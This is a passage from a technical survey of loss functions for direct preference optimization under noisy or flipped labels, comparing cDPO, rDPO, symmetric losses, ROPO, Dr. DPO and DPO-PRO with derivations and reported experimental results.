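$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m).$$

In the short form of the loss, cDPO adds $\varepsilon$ times the margin, while rDPO subtracts $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the margin. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this factor is 0.125, so rDPO is equivalent to label smoothing with a setting of −0.125. Flipped labels make the evaluators' preferences look less decided than they were, and the subtracted term corrects for this by increasing the fitted margins.

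Both methods only add a straight line to the DPO loss, so both stay convex in the margin, unlike the mixture likelihood.

### What each loss does with a label it disagrees with

The table shows gradient weights for a flip rate of 10%. The last column gives the average push toward A on a pair where the evaluator actually prefers A and the model already favors A by a margin of 4. It is 0.9 times the weight at +4 minus 0.1 times the weight at −4. Without flips, DPO's push on this pair would be 0.018.

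| Loss ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) | Weight at $m=-4$ | Weight at $m=0$ | Weight at $m=4$ | Average push with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.082 |
| cDPO | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.162 |
| rDPO | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| Mixture likelihood | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

At a margin of −4, the mixture gives the label almost no weight, and cDPO gives it slightly less weight than plain DPO does. rDPO gives it more weight than DPO, although the original complaint was that DPO gives such labels too much. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on a flipped label, rDPO moves the model in the wrong direction faster than either DPO or cDPO. The correct labels offset this because each one at +4 now has a weight of 0.14 instead of 0.02, and nine of them slightly outweigh one wrong label at 1.11. Averaged over the ten labels, the net weight is exactly the 0.018 that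 clean data would have given.

rDPO relies on having enough similar pairs for the labeling errors to cancel out, rather than on identifying which labels are wrong. If a dataset has few pairs of some kind, the errors in those pairs may not cancel.

### A loss with no bottom

The gradient weight of rDPO is the DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it never falls below that amount, which is 0.125 for a flip rate of 10% and 2 for 40%. At a 10% flip rate, the loss on a single pair therefore falls by at least 0.125 for every unit the margin grows, without limit. Plain DPO never quite reaches its minimum on a single pair either, but its loss can't go below zero, and its gradient weight approaches zero as the margin grows.

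Repeated votes show where the trouble starts. If a fraction $q$ of the labels on a pair favor A, the average rDPO loss is lowest at

$$\hat p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and eight votes out of ten for A, the corrected probability is 0.875, a sensible correction of 0.8. With nine votes it is 1, which requires an infinite margin. With ten votes it is 1.125, which no margin can produce, so the margin keeps growing throughout training. In most language datasets, every pair has only one label and is therefore unanimous.

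Sharing parameters across pairs limits the margins. If a model has to treat similar pairs alike, the flipped labels among them push the margin in the opposite direction from the correct ones, and the average margin settles at a finite value. A large language model is flexible enough to fit almost every label separately. When it does, rDPO keeps raising all the margins at a steady rate, including those on wrong labels, until the developer stops training.

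This runaway comes from combining the correction with the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same derivation works for other losses, including the squared loss of IPO, $(m-\tfrac12)^2$. For IPO, the corrected loss is, apart from a constant, $\big(m - \tfrac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}\big)^2$. This loss has its minimum at a finite margin, which is 0.625 instead of 0.5 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The correction only raises IPO's target, which is equivalent to using a smaller $\beta$, so a developer who already tunes $\beta$ gains nothing from it.

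### The guarantee for rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues prove how close rDPO comes to the best possible policy, meaning the language model that is optimal for the true reward. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The developer knows $\varepsilon$, and every label flips independently at that rate.
- Honest preferences follow Bradley–Terry.
- The policy is log-linear. Each answer has $d$ fixed features, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant for the prompt. For a language model, this amounts to freezing everything except the last layer.
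- The weights stay within a fixed bound, and some choice of weights gives the optimal policy.
- The answers in the data, which come from the starting model, vary in every direction of the feature space. Comparisons reveal nothing about a feature on which the answers never differ.

With $n$ pairs, the error in the learned weights $\hat\theta$ is then, with high probability,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right),$$

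where $\theta^*$ are the optimal weights and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the logistic function takes over the margins the model can produce. (This version leaves out a factor for how widely the answers in the data vary.) A similar bound holds for the shortfall in average reward. To guarantee a shortfall of at most $\Delta$, it is enough to have about

$$n \ge \frac{\kappa\, d}{\Delta^2\gamma^2\beta^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

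pairs, where $\kappa$ is small when the starting model's answers cover the features well. Flips therefore multiply the amount of data needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as in the voting calculation.

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the rDPO loss correct on average but increases its variance. A flip changes the loss on a pair by $|m|/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the loss has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\,|m|/(1-2\varepsilon)$. That is 0.375 times the margin at a flip rate of 10% and 2.45 times the margin at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance stays bounded without the division. However, the useful signal then shrinks by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve.

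The bound is good evidence of how the difficulty grows with $\varepsilon$ but poor evidence of how much data anyone needs. If margins can reach 5, the slope $\gamma$ is only 0.0066, and the bound requires about 1,400 times as many pairs as it would with all margins near zero. For neural networks, whose features change during training, the theorem leaves an error term that more data doesn't shrink. The limit on the weights also rules out runaway margins by assumption. The theorem gives no matching result for plain DPO on flipped labels, so it doesn't show that plain DPO would do worse.

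### The experiments of 2024

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the losses on a task where they controlled the noise. A GPT-2 model had to write a positive continuation of an IMDb movie review, given its first 20 tokens. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team generated four continuations for each opening, paired them, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and flipped 40% of the labels. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or about one and a half passes through the data.

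| Method | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The spread of the scores suggests that nearly every review was clearly positive or clearly negative, so a mean of 0.88 corresponds to roughly one negative review in eight. The flips did not lower rDPO's score, but the conditions were close to ideal for it because the flips were random, the method used the correct $\varepsilon$, and training stopped before the margins had much time to grow.

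cDPO's low score follows from its formula. Before the flips, the label always went to the review with the higher score, so honest preferences were unanimous. With 40% flips, the recorded labels favor the better review 60% of the time. Plain DPO then aims for a probability of 0.60, a margin of 0.41. cDPO aims for 0.52, a margin of only 0.08, which leaves the model very close to where it started. Some of this handicap is a matter of scale, and a smaller $\beta$ might have removed it.

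Smoothing hurt DPO but helped ordinary RLHF on the same task. When the team trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then optimized against it, the score was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss.

The other test of rDPO used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, whose real error rate is unknown. The researchers trained rDPO with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, found that 0.1 gave the best results, and used 0.1 for cDPO as well. A language model then judged the answers against the preferred answers in the dataset. For GPT-2, the win rate improved over the starting model by 22.2% with DPO, 18.3% with cDPO and 24.3% with rDPO. For the larger Llama-2-7b, the figures were 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%. cDPO again did worse than DPO, which makes no correction, though its $\varepsilon$ was chosen for rDPO. The advantage of rDPO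 over DPO is less certain, since the rDPO result was the best of four settings of $\varepsilon$.

### How the two losses have fared since

Later results are harder to interpret because the literature confuses cDPO with rDPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the formula for "rDPO" with a plus sign where the minus should be, which makes it cDPO. Common software also makes the two easy to confuse. In TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, a single setting, `label_smoothing`, supplies the flip rate to both methods, and the user switches from cDPO to rDPO by changing the loss type to "robust" (*TRL documentation*, 2024). The current page, *DPO Trainer*, still uses that setting for the flip rate of the robust loss. In code from PyTorch, a setting with the same name produces only the cDPO loss. If a paper reports "label smoothing of 0.1" without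 the loss type, readers can't tell whether the loss penalizes the margin or rewards it.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) report the cleanest recent test of rDPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They trained a log-linear policy on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, and gave rDPO the true share of flipped labels, 30%. This setup matches the theorem closely. They measured how far each policy was from the one that plain DPO learns on clean labels, using KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where lower is better.

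| Which 30% of labels were flipped | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| The pairs whose answers differ most in their features | 0.155 | 0.304 |
| Pairs chosen to steer the model to an attacker's target | 0.289 | 1.079 |

rDPO cut the damage from random label flips to a quarter, on average over ten runs. But when the flips followed a pattern, it did two to four times worse than plain DPO, even though $\varepsilon$ still exactly matched the share of labels that were flipped.

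Both results follow from the bonus term. In a log-linear policy, this term adds a constant push along the average difference in features between labeled winners and losers. Random flips shrink this average but don't change its direction, so adding more of it makes up for the shrinkage. Flips aimed at the most influential pairs can turn the average toward the wrong answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, rDPO then adds 0.75 times this corrupted average to every step.

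Even annotators who aren't attackers can make systematic mistakes. If they tend to err in one direction, for instance on long answers, the bonus will amplify that bias too.

Both losses look weak as baselines for full language models. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared several methods with plain DPO on UltraFeedback without adding any label flips. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and used a reward model to judge each on seven sets of prompts. cDPO won less than half the time against DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons, with an average win rate of 46%. rDPO did so in 14, with an average of 49%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the largest model's answers instead, rDPO won 51% on one set of prompts and just under 49% on another, roughly a tie.

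The formulas predict a near tie for short training. While margins are close to zero, the three methods push every pair in the same direction and differ only in strength. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight is about 0.5 for DPO, 0.4 for cDPO and 0.63 for rDPO. Cho and colleagues made a single pass over the data with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients and so cancels much of a constant difference in strength.

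rDPO had one big success in their experiments. On HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dataset in which better-written answers replace the original winners, it beat plain DPO 79% of the time on average. Across all 57 of their comparisons on four datasets it averaged 55.5%, the second-best result of any method, but without HH-Golden the average drops to about 47%. The labels in HH-Golden are presumably among the most reliable in the study, since the winners were written to be better. The likeliest explanation is that rDPO's extra push pays off when the labeled winner really is better nearly every time. That would make it a success at learning from good labels faster, and it says little about resistance to bad ones.

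The results with artificial flips are more damaging because rDPO was designed for random flips. Cho and colleagues flipped labels at random in two other public datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, and compared rDPO with plain DPO trained on the same flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, rDPO won 44% of the time on Nectar and 40% on ORPO-mix. With 30% flipped, it won 48% and 42%. On a separate set of 80 prompts, they compared a small model trained with rDPO on flipped labels against DPO trained on clean labels. The rDPO model won 49% of the time when 5% of its labels were flipped, but only 27% when 30% were.

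These numbers don't refute the theorem, since a fine-tuned language model isn't log-linear and Cho and colleagues don't report which $\varepsilon$ they used. One of their citations for rDPO also points to a different method, which corrects for length. Still, the numbers fairly represent what happens when someone uses rDPO off the shelf, and they are very different from the IMDb result.

### Setting the wrong flip rate

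In practice the developer never knows $\varepsilon$ exactly, so it matters how each loss behaves when the setting is off. Suppose evaluators honestly prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of labels flip, so that 74% of the recorded labels favor A. With plenty of labels, the methods end up at these probabilities:

| Assumed $\varepsilon$ | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
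| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | no minimum | approaches 1 |

No setting of $\varepsilon$ makes cDPO correct, and every increase moves its answer further from 0.90. The margin stays finite and keeps the right sign, though, so a poor choice of $\varepsilon$ is never disastrous. rDPO and the mixture agree when $\varepsilon$ is right or too low, and a value that is too low still improves on plain DPO. If $\varepsilon$ is too high, the labels are more consistent than the assumed flip rate allows, and both losses push the margin up. The mixture's gradient fades as the margin grows, but rDPO's does not, so under rDPO the margin increases until training ends.

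The overestimate doesn't have to be large to cause this. If the true flip rate is $\varepsilon_0$, rDPO multiplies the distance between $p$ and 1/2 by $(1-2\varepsilon_0)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that a setting between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. If a developer picks 0.2 and the true rate is 0.05, the factor is 1.5, and the loss has no minimum on any pair with an honest preference above 83%, a true margin of only 1.6. I would therefore set $\varepsilon$ for rDPO towards the low end of the plausible range.

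Held-out data is of limited help in choosing $\varepsilon$. The rDPO loss on held-out pairs can't be used, because a larger $\varepsilon$ gives a lower loss whenever the average margin is positive, whatever the true flip rate. The mixture likelihood doesn't have this problem, because it assigns proper probabilities to the labels. Chowdhury and colleagues used accuracy on held-out labels instead of the rDPO loss. Random flips pull every model's accuracy towards 1/2 by the same factor, so the most accurate model should still score highest if the test set is large enough. But accuracy can miss most of the correction's effect, because it depends only on the sign of each margin and the correction mostly changes the size.

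No single value of $\varepsilon$ is right for every pair if the error rate varies between pairs. Luo and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both criticize cDPO and rDPO for treating every comparison alike. Suppose half the pairs are easy and never mislabeled, while evaluators flip 20% of the labels on the other half. The average error rate is 10%, so a careful developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On the hard pairs, rDPO then recovers only three-quarters of the distance between the honest preference and 1/2. On the easy pairs, which need no correction, it increases that distance by a quarter, and for any honest preference above 90%, no finite margin minimizes the loss.

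## Loss functions that tolerate random flips at an unknown rate

The mixture likelihood and rDPO both require a flip rate, which developers rarely know, and rDPO inflates margins badly if the guess is too high. Developers can instead use a loss for which the best model is the same at every flip rate below 1/2, so they don't have to estimate the rate.

### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, found a condition on the loss that makes this possible for classifiers. The loss on a label and the loss on the reversed label must always add up to the same constant:

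$$\ell(m) + \ell(-m) = K.$$

Suppose a model's average loss on the honest labels is $L$. If every label were reversed, its average loss would be $K - L$. With each label flipping at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average loss on the recorded labels is

$$(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon(K - L) = (1-2\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon K.$$

With a symmetric loss, random flips multiply the differences between models' losses by $1-2\varepsilon$ and add the same constant to every model's loss. Neither change affects which model has the lowest loss. The rDPO correction is therefore pointless for a symmetric loss, because it only shifts and rescales the loss.

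DPO's logistic loss fails the condition. Its two losses differ by the margin, so they add up to $2\ell(m) + m$, which is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 4.04 at a margin of 4. The sigmoid loss meets it with $K = 1$:

$$\ell_{\text{sig}}(m) = \sigma(-m) = 1 - \sigma(m).$$

The sigmoid loss is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Minimizing it maximizes the average probability of the labels, whereas DPO maximizes their average log-probability. A single label that the model strongly contradicts can have a DPO loss of 5 or 10, but its sigmoid loss is never more than 1.

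Ghosh and colleagues also cover error rates that vary between examples, as long as each stays below 1/2. If some model has zero loss on correct labels, it also has the lowest loss on labels with random flips. Otherwise, training on the noisy labels can raise the loss on correct labels by a factor of up to $1/(1-2\varepsilon_{\max})$, where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the highest error rate on any example. If $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 40%, this factor is 5. Human preferences are rarely unanimous, so the weaker guarantee is the relevant one here.

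### What the sigmoid loss gives up

A convex symmetric loss must be linear. If $\ell(m)$ is convex, then so is $\ell(-m)$, which makes $K - \ell(-m)$ concave. By the symmetry condition, $K - \ell(-m)$ equals $\ell(m)$, so $\ell$ is both convex and concave. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves more generally that a convex loss tolerates random flips only if it is linear. The linear loss $1 - m$ is called the "unhinged loss" because, as *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes, it has no lower bound. Its slope is the same at every margin, so the margins grow for as long as training lasts.

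The sigmoid and linear losses are limiting cases of methods that use a flip rate. As the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/2, the mixture likelihood becomes a multiple of the sigmoid loss plus a constant, and rDPO, suitably rescaled, becomes the linear loss. Choosing the sigmoid loss is in effect using the mixture likelihood and assuming that nearly half the labels are flipped.

The sigmoid loss also gives up calibrated probabilities. If a fraction $q$ of the labels on a pair favor A, the average loss is

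$$q\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) + (1-q)\,\sigma(m) = q - (2q-1)\,\sigma(m).$$

Whenever $q$ is above 1/2, the expected loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the optimal margin is infinite whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The best model depends only on which side of 1/2 $q$ is on. Flips change $q$ but never move it across 1/2, so they leave the optimum unchanged. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) describes the trade-off between this robustness and recovering probabilities. The logistic loss is "strictly proper", meaning that it recovers probabilities, but on flipped data these are the probabilities of the flipped labels.

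Finally, a model trained with the sigmoid loss learns little from pairs it gets badly wrong. The gradient weight is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which peaks at 0.25 when the margin $m$ is 0 and drops to 0.007 at a margin of −5, where DPO's weight is 0.993. As with the mixture likelihood, training will therefore hardly correct a model that has learned a bad shortcut.

### Symmetric losses on preference pairs

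*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to preferences in a method called SymPO, which keeps DPO's margin and replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one. The paper proves that the resulting language model has a higher average true reward than the reference model.

The proof relies on the learned reward ranking outputs in the right order. Training multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that increases with the learned reward. The gain in average true reward $r$ is exactly the covariance between $r$ and this factor:

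$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r, w).$$

If the ranking is right, better answers get larger factors and the covariance is positive. This result doesn't depend on the sizes of the learned rewards, but being better than the reference model is a weak guarantee.

To show that the ranking is right, Nishimori and colleagues assume unlimited data, a majority that honestly prefers the better output in each pair, and some chance of a direct comparison between any two outputs. Their theorem, as stated, covers a broad class of losses that includes DPO's logistic loss and would leave symmetric losses with no advantage, but the proof also requires that differences between rewards can achieve as low a loss as margins chosen freely for each pair. With flipped labels, the logistic loss can fail to meet this condition. In the earlier example of four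 outputs, a 10% flip rate produced margins that no rewards could match, and the fit put Y above Z. It would do so even if evaluators compared Y with Z once in a million pairs. The sigmoid loss only requires every margin to be large and have the right sign, and scaling up the true reward achieves that for all pairs at once.

The assumption about direct comparisons rarely holds for language data. Suppose evaluators never compare Y with Z. The sigmoid loss pushes Y far above X, X far above W, and Z far above W, but does not determine the order of Y and Z, even with perfect labels. The logistic loss would get the order right on clean labels because it fits the size of each margin.

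Nishimori and colleagues also claim robustness to errors that are more common in one direction. Their argument works for an annotator who leans towards whichever answer comes first. If software shuffles the answers, each pair has the same chance of an error, and the errors act like random flips. But their own example is an annotator who favors GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality, and shuffling doesn't remove that bias. Suppose 60% of evaluators actually prefer the GPT-3 answer to some prompt, but 40% of their votes are flipped to the GPT-4 answer. The GPT-4 answer then gets 64% of the labels, and a model trained with a symmetric loss will rank it higher.

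They tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The reward was the digit itself, and labels followed Bradley–Terry, so the larger of two neighboring digits won only 73% of the time even before any flips. A small network trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. The table shows how often it gave the larger digit a higher reward, averaged over five runs. (The ramp loss is a straight line cut off at 0 and 1.)

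| Labels flipped | Logistic | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 77.7% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 61.6% |

The logistic loss probably did badly because the network memorized wrong labels. The data contain over 200 pairs for every combination of two digits, so a network that treated all images of a digit alike would easily learn the correct preference from the majority of labels, even with 10% flipped. The sigmoid and ramp losses resist memorization because their gradients are close to zero for labels that the network strongly contradicts.

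The unhinged loss did poorly even without flips. It pushes every reward to an extreme, and the network's output could only range from −20 to 20. It ordered about 78% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half right, which is almost exactly the score of a reward that gives 20 to the digits 5 to 9 and −20 to the rest.

The results for language models show the same pattern, but the differences are smaller. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with reference answers. Going from no flips to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5%, and the sigmoid loss's fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. The sigmoid loss's lead thus grew from 3.0 points to 5.2. The initial lead could reflect errors already in the data, or the loss may just suit this training setup. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with 40%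 flips, the sigmoid loss scored 82.1%, the ramp loss 79.7% and DPO 79.6%. rDPO did no better than DPO in either case, even with the correct flip rate, but that comparison is hard to trust because the paper's appendix prints the rDPO formula with the wrong sign.

### ROPO: a mixture of the two losses

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps some of the logistic loss. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

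$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} \propto -\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m),$$

with $\alpha = 14$ in the main experiments. The table shows the gradient weights, scaled so that each loss has a weight of 1 at a margin of 0.

| Fitted margin | DPO | Sigmoid | ROPO ($\alpha = 14$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.99 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

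ROPO's weight peaks near a margin of 0 and falls to about a quarter of the peak when the model strongly contradicts the label. Because the weight never reaches zero, training can still correct the model's confident mistakes.

The noise-tolerance theorem covers only the sigmoid part of the loss. If labels flip at random at a rate below 1/2 and the model is free to choose the best probability for every pair, that part is minimized by giving the majority's choice probability 1. Liang and colleagues keep the logistic part because they want softer probabilities, but this makes the optimum depend on the flip rate again. For example, if evaluators honestly prefer A 90% of the time and $\alpha = 14$, the best fitted probability for A is 99.2% without flips and 96.5% with 20% flips. With plain DPO, it would fall from 90% to 74%. ROPO is therefore much less sensitive to flips than DPO, but it is overconfident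 both with and without them.

The full ROPO method also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and then trains again. On Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in that top 20% had flipped labels when ranked by ROPO's loss, compared with about 34% when ranked by DPO's. For each removed prompt, the model writes several new answers. ROPO pairs them with the original answers, always labels the new answer as the loser, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

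With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model at these rates:

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new answers | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

At 40% flips, changing the loss adds 3.7 points and filtering adds only another 1.7, even though Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without flips, the new loss does slightly worse than DPO, as expected of a method that discounts labels.

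### Optimizing for a worst case near the data

Distributionally robust optimization is designed for cases where the data may not match the world. The developer defines a family of plausible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and looks for the decision that does best under the worst of them (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024).

Several versions of DPO use this idea to prepare for changes after training. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses a change in the mix of prompts, and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses a change in whose preferences count. However, optimizing for the true worst case is a poor defense against wrong labels, because the worst distribution for a model gives extra weight to pairs whose labels contradict its predictions,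 which include the mislabeled ones.

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), does the reverse, although the paper describes it as optimizing against a worst case. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr.DPO}} = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\log \sigma(m)}{\beta'}\right)\right] = -\beta'\log \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\right].$$

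The derivation maximizes the log-likelihood, rather than the loss, over reweighted versions of the dataset, so it picks the version that the model fits best. Each pair gets a multiplier proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, which gives more influence to pairs that agree with the model. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) studied the general form in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, where the sign of one parameter determines whether outliers count for more or for less. Dr. DPO uses the sign that makes them count for less.

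The extra parameter $\beta'$ controls how strongly Dr. DPO reduces the influence of pairs with low log-likelihood. Suppose one correctly labeled pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and one flipped pair has −1.0. Plain DPO gives the flipped pair 6.6 times the gradient weight of the correct one. With $\beta' = 1$, the default, the ratio falls to 2.7. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the flipped pair has almost no influence. As $\beta'$ grows very large, Dr. DPO becomes plain DPO.

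At its default setting of $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO's loss is $-\log \mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)]$. Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the average sigmoid loss, so Dr. DPO and SymPO have the same best model at this setting. The symmetry theorem covers both, but it does not cover Dr. DPO with other values of $\beta'$. The Dr. DPO paper's own guarantee is less useful because its proof drops a minus sign. The argument gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood of the correct labels, but a guarantee would need a lower bound.

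The two methods differ in small batches. Dr. DPO scales each pair's weight by the average over the batch, so with one pair per batch it reduces to plain DPO. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) makes the same point about tilted losses in general.

Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data. With no added flips, DPO ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly and Dr. DPO 66.2%. With 40% of labels flipped, they ranked 55.2% and 58.8% correctly. Dr. DPO was better throughout, but it lost almost as much accuracy as DPO. Dr. DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 56.7% without flips to 61.7% with 40% flips. Reversing labels at random shouldn't improve a model, so the win rates are probably too noisy to support fine comparisons.

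DPO-PRO has a narrower ambiguity set. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, trust the prompts and answers and doubt only the label probabilities. For each pair, the method needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that evaluators prefer A, and it considers every probability $p$ with

$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q).$$

The worst case is always the $p$ that contradicts the model most. If the model favors A, that is $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, and if it favors B, the minus becomes a plus. Because the losses for the two labels differ by exactly the margin, the worst-case loss is

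$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m) + \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\;|m|,$$

apart from a cap that keeps $p$ between 0 and 1. So DPO-PRO is DPO with a penalty on confidence, and the penalty is heaviest on evenly split pairs. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, the best fitted probability is 0.67. For any $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is exactly zero.

The penalty in DPO-PRO makes the model more cautious but does not undo flips. Flips have already pulled $q$ towards 1/2, and the penalty pulls the model further in the same direction, much as cDPO does. If every pair has a single label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes, and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. The penalty therefore has an effect only with repeated votes, a judge that reports probabilities, or artificially smoothed labels.

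The test results are mixed. Kim and colleagues added flips to the label probabilities for UltraFeedback and tried three values of $\rho$. They then used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, range over $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 27.2–32.6% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.0–27.8% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0–24.1% |

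With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO lost to both other methods at every setting, even though Dr. DPO had only two pairs per batch to compare. DPO-PRO won with 60% flipped, but at that rate most labels favor the worse answer, so a method that learns less from them does less harm. In a second test, language models wrote reward functions for a maternal health program whose staff can make only a limited number of calls. With 30% flips, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. Without flips, DPO-PRO won only 35.3%, and it is hard to see why flips would help it so much.

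Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply worst-case reasoning to the rewards themselves. They subtract a penalty from each output's estimated reward, with the largest penalties for outputs that evaluators rarely compared. The penalty addresses a lack of comparisons more than wrong labels, and in their small language-model test it left accuracy unchanged at 58%.

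### What takes the place of the flip rate

None of these losses contains $\varepsilon$, but each has a setting that does a similar job.

| Method | Setting to choose | How it relates to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| SymPO | $\beta$, the steepness of the loss | Uneven error rates can require a steeper loss |
| ROPO | $\alpha$ and the share of pairs to remove | The share is a guess at how many labels are bad |
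| Dr. DPO | $\beta'$ | The best value falls as flips increase |
| DPO-PRO | $\rho$ | Larger values help when flips are common |

ROPO comes closest to requiring the flip rate as an input. Liang and colleagues recommend removing 20% of pairs because they believe 20 to 30% of preference labels are typically noisy. They also found that a smaller $\alpha$ worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summaries. Wu and colleagues suggest $\beta' = 1$ as a default but acknowledge that new tasks may require searching for a better value.

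SymPO comes closest to needing no flip rate, since its only setting is the $\beta$ that DPO already has. But in SymPO, $\beta$ also determines how far the log-odds must move against a label before the label's gradient weight becomes small. The weight drops to a tenth of its peak after a move of about 36 units when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$. Ghosh and colleagues suggest choosing the steepness of the loss, which $\beta$ sets here, by cross-validation.

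As with rDPO, a developer can compare settings by their accuracy on noisy held-out labels. This works because the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 for a correct one, is symmetric.

A symmetric loss still needs more data as flips increase, and the amount again grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. On the digit pairs, accuracy with the sigmoid loss fell from 91% to 69% when 40% of labels were flipped, although the ideal model for that loss was the same in both cases.

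## A few labels wrong in arbitrary ways: sparse corrections and trimming

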